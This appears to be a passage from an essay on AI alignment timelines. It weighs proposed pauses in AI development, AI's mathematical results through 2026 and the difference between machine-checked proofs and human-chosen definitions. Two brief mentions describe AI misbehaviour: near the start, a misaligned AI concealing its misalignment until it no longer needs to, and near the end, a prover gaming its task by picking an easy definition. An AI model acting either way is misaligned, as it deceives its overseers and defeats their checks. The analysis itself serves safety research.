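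Kokotajlo argues against a pause of only a few months because he expects several new kinds of AI to appear in sequence before superintelligence, and thinks developers will have to stop more than once, reassess, and perhaps start training again. Some failures may also stay hidden, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation can conceal its misalignment until it no longer needs to. More researchers would not remove these delays. If alignment is still unsolved when the planned pause ends, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

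Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for far less in September 2026, when he called on AI companies to slow down and spoke of "an extra year or two". On Roger's figures, if powerful AI is otherwise five years away, two extra years at 20% growth would raise the share of alignment work completed from 25% to 36%, or from 50% to 72%. Ten extra years would finish the work in either case. On Soares's figures, both extensions are too short, because the chain would still have ten years left to run fifteen years from now. Amodei's request makes most sense for someone who thinks that the remaining work is mostly testing and repair, or that AI systems safe enough to help with the rest are almost ready.

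## Whether AI mathematicians can shorten the wait

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from solving school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis. That makes Kokotajlo's hope that AI could finish the work on alignment in a few years look less far-fetched. But the Riemann hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1859, and most questions in alignment still don't have one.

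### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Results in research were more modest. Earlier that year Terence Tao and three colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that develops computer programs by testing variants and keeping the better ones, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved slightly on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Tao described AI's record at that stage as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

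In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a test called First Proof. They took ten questions from their own research, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data, and gave entrants a week to answer them with AI systems. Nobody graded the answers officially. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, puts the number solved at six to eight, while Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that as many as eight were at least partly solved. OpenAI acknowledges in *First Proof submissions* that people picked the best of a few attempts for some questions, so its results partly measure human judgement.

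The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them before he died in 1996, give a better idea of the failure rate. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists them on a website, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes what happened when AI users found it. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that AI alone had solved an Erdős problem for the first time. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer himself in 1977. Ten days later, the pair had a solution to a different problem that nobody could trace to earlier work. In January, a team led by DeepMind tried 700 problems marked as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

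That same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. The model found a counterexample using number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

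In the autumn the results became larger and harder to read. On 8 September OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that the standard equations for fluids can break down. In the proof, an outside force acts on an idealised fluid at rest and drives its speed to infinity in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost five million messages, and that an OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars. Another AI model then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

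On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, and warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. It also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had seen as a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model then solved half of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but not that it predicts no massless particles.

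On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI. He chose to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he says Claude then "far outpaced me".

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Checking by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 20 May | Mathematicians read the proof and simplified it |
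| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | 8 September | Lean accepts the proof, and the Clay Institute is reviewing it |
| Yang–Mills, first half | 26 October | Five physicists approved the formal statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Several independent programs accept the proof, but no person has read all of it |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | 20 November | Incomplete, because a data file is missing |

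The last result is by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that nobody can fully check it until Alpöge and Buckmaster release the numerical data behind one of its steps.

### What Lean can certify

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, estimates that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. Nobody could referee that in the usual way, but the volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day.

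The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they checked:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where specialists in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two separate programs compared them.
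4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof. That result assumes set theory, whose consistency Hilbert wanted to prove and nobody has proved to everyone's satisfaction. In practice a bug is the greater worry, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another.

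A program can do everything on the list except the first item, which needs people who know what the hypothesis means. People had done this for the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed, but Yang–Mills took longer. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to confirm that its Lean code matched the official problem, and 15 days after the announcement they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

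They did not have to understand it, because they were comparing the code with a problem that specialists had written down in 2000. A committee that received a machine-checked proof that some AI is friendly would have no such text. Its members would have to decide for themselves whether the definition in the code matched what people meant by "friendly", because Lean cannot check that.

### How mathematicians' forecasts fared

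The Week's *Proof* recalls that in 2000 Alain Connes, another Fields medallist, called the seven Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers". These problems include Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis. His remark was true of the computers of 2000, and it is hard to mark as wrong because he set no date for judging it.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be writing papers as good as the best few of 2025. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the papers must be in number theory and of the standard of the *Annals*, the AI must work without detailed guidance, and each paper may use at most $100,000 of computing. Litt is the judge. He offered odds of 3 to 1, which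 make sense only for someone who puts AI's chance below 25%.

Less than a year later, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). If he does, his forecast of 25% will have a Brier score of 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Neither of the year's best-known results settles the bet, because the unit distance problem isn't number theory and Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis. Litt deserves credit for revising his view before either result appeared.

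In July 2025, after the Olympiad results, Litt had also asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." He added that some or all of the obstacles might be solved soon (quoted in Willison, 2025). His warning against certainty was reasonable, and the proof came sixteen months later.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus did no better. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that just before the announcement they expected a proof around 2035, and that as late as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz adds that many of them don't update their numbers often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, a median eight or nine years away implies a 7 or 8% chance of one within a year, so the early proof alone doesn't discredit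 their forecast. The miss looks worse alongside other forecasts. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime. Gasarch had allowed 10 to 20 years for the Unique Games Conjecture, which was settled in seven months. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window was 0.05%.

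People may now be overcorrecting. Mowshowitz reports that within about a week of the proof, the probability in betting markets that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. He calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low and has no strong opinion on the new figure. The market forecast at least specifies an event, a date and a probability, so anyone can score it at the start of 2028.

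One objection to drawing lessons from AI's successes is that people hear about the problems that happened to suit AI. That objection applied well to the Erdős problems, where 344 of DeepMind's 353 attempts failed. It applies less well to the Riemann hypothesis because, as Yudkowsky pointed out after the proof, people had been singling out that problem for decades before anyone knew which ones AI would solve.

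### Where people had already shown the way

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished insight from grind, which is progress that needs only money and hard work, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as their example of insight. How much insight did the AI systems supply in 2026?

For Navier–Stokes they started from a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years. The pair built a solution from infinitely many layers, each well behaved, whose sum broke down. The outside force in their construction was too rough for the official problem, but the AI found a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster also suspected that OpenAI had drawn on work he and Alpöge had done using its models, but the company denies this.

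The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official version of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If Witten is right, the proof was delayed mostly by a lack of labour, which AI then supplied. He thinks there is no similar path to the second half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

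The quasi-Riemann proof was similar, in that Keating found many familiar ideas in it that people had toyed with but never put together. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. Tao had said in March, in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that the problem probably needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge supplied the setting for the proof, but he credits Claude with steps that astonished him. The proof is the best candidate for real insight by an AI, but nobody can say how strong a candidate it is until someone has understood it.

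Alignment has a few problems that look like Balaban's. The proof that a program can meet the logical induction criterion gives no useful estimate of how soon the program's prices become good, and an AI might find one or show that none exists. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents assumes that two minds make the same predictions, and extending it to minds that predict differently is at least close to being an exact question. Given what AI systems proved in 2026, such questions may now take days. The half-lives of 69 and 117 years for famous conjectures would then be a poor guide to how long this step takes. But a faster prover is little help to people who don't know what to ask it to prove, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2025 that they did not know what their next foothold would look like.

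### Proving a theorem and finding a definition

If Hilbert had owned a machine in 1928 that could prove any provable theorem in a day, it would have exposed the gaps in Ackermann's consistency proofs before Hilbert announced in Bologna that they were nearly finished. It could also have proved Gödel's theorems about Hilbert's axioms roughly three years early, if anyone had thought to ask. But it could not have shown that the decision problem has no solution, because that required an exact definition of a mechanical method, and nobody gave an accepted one until 1936.

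AI's successes with the Erdős problems also depended on people defining the problems first. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version before listing it. DeepMind's test used 353 problems that people had already written in formal logic.

They might still help with definitions. In October 2025 several mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of permutations (ways of shuffling a deck of cards) with an especially complicated set of shuffles between them. It produced a program of about 50 lines. While working out what the program did, they found that for some deck sizes it built enormous cubes in many dimensions, a structure nobody had noticed for fifty years. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the group, said they had asked for something else. A researcher who wants to know which features of the world a mind should have concepts for could get ideas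 by studying AI output in the same way.

AI should also be good at testing definitions. A counterexample to Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition of actual causation took two years to appear. A system that can disprove an Erdős conjecture could probably search for such counterexamples much faster, and it could prove, as Beckers did by hand, that two rival definitions always agree. This would help a great deal in cryptography, where everyone agrees that a cipher has failed if an attacker can read the message. For actual causation, people have to judge whether the definition gives the wrong answer in each case, and they disagree. Finding counterexamples faster would bring up these disagreements sooner but wouldn't settle them.

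The summary of Litt's September 2026 conversation with an investor, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), says that models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but struggle to build theories and find the right questions. That was eleven weeks before the Riemann proof, so it may already be too pessimistic. Still, the proof is only indirect evidence about building theories. Any new concepts in it had to make the proof work, and Lean could check whether it did, but there is no such test for a concept of what is good for people.

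### Faster proofs and a nearer deadline

A small calculation shows how much the split between proving and defining matters. Suppose that a theory needs D years of work on definitions and P years of proving at human speed, and that AI makes the proving s times faster. If the two kinds of work take turns, the total is

T = D + P/s

If the theory needs 10 years of defining and 20 of proving, it takes 30 years without AI. If AI makes proving ten times faster, the total falls to 12 years. If AI makes proving a thousand times faster, the total is still just over 10 years.

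People who expect AI to compress decades into a few years have to argue that D will shrink too. They have a fair case, because researchers often discover that a definition is inadequate by trying to prove things with it. Hilbert's school, for example, needed years of failed attempts to learn what a consistency proof could look like. If half of the ten years is spent waiting for results like those, faster proofs would cut the total to about five years.

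A sceptic can answer that definitions may get harder to write when people no longer follow the proofs. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after Alpöge's announcement that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes both. Calegari defended the release and thinks the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin.

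An unread proof is less of a problem for someone who only wants a guarantee than for a mathematician, and Dalrymple's gatekeeper relies on this. The greater danger is a flaw in the definition, as when Rivest broke Rabin's cipher without finding any mistake in the proof.

The definition therefore has to stay short enough for people to read and argue about, which will be hard if AI systems write the definitions too. A system trained to produce certified theorems could do so most easily by choosing a definition that is easy to satisfy, and readers might have to notice that one line is missing among thousands. There could also be many definitions to read. Bloom already complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read or ever will, with proofs written and checked by an AI. Mathematicians can at least demand a Lean file before they spend time on a proof, but nobody has a program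 that rejects bad definitions of "good for people". This is why Wentworth wants to understand the foundations before he hands the work to an AI.

The same abilities could also bring dangerous AI nearer. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI (Mowshowitz reprints his response). Understanding AI allows that he may be right, but also that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI could then keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. But programming is a large part of building AI, so even this narrower skill could bring the deadline closer.

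Suppose, again with invented numbers, that dangerous AI was 35 years away and the theory would have taken 30 years, 20 for proofs and 10 for definitions. The theory would have been ready five years before dangerous AI. If AI now does the proofs almost instantly but also makes dangerous AI only eight years away, the theory takes ten years and is ready two years too late. If faster proofs also halve the time spent on definitions, the theory takes five years and is ready three years before dangerous AI.
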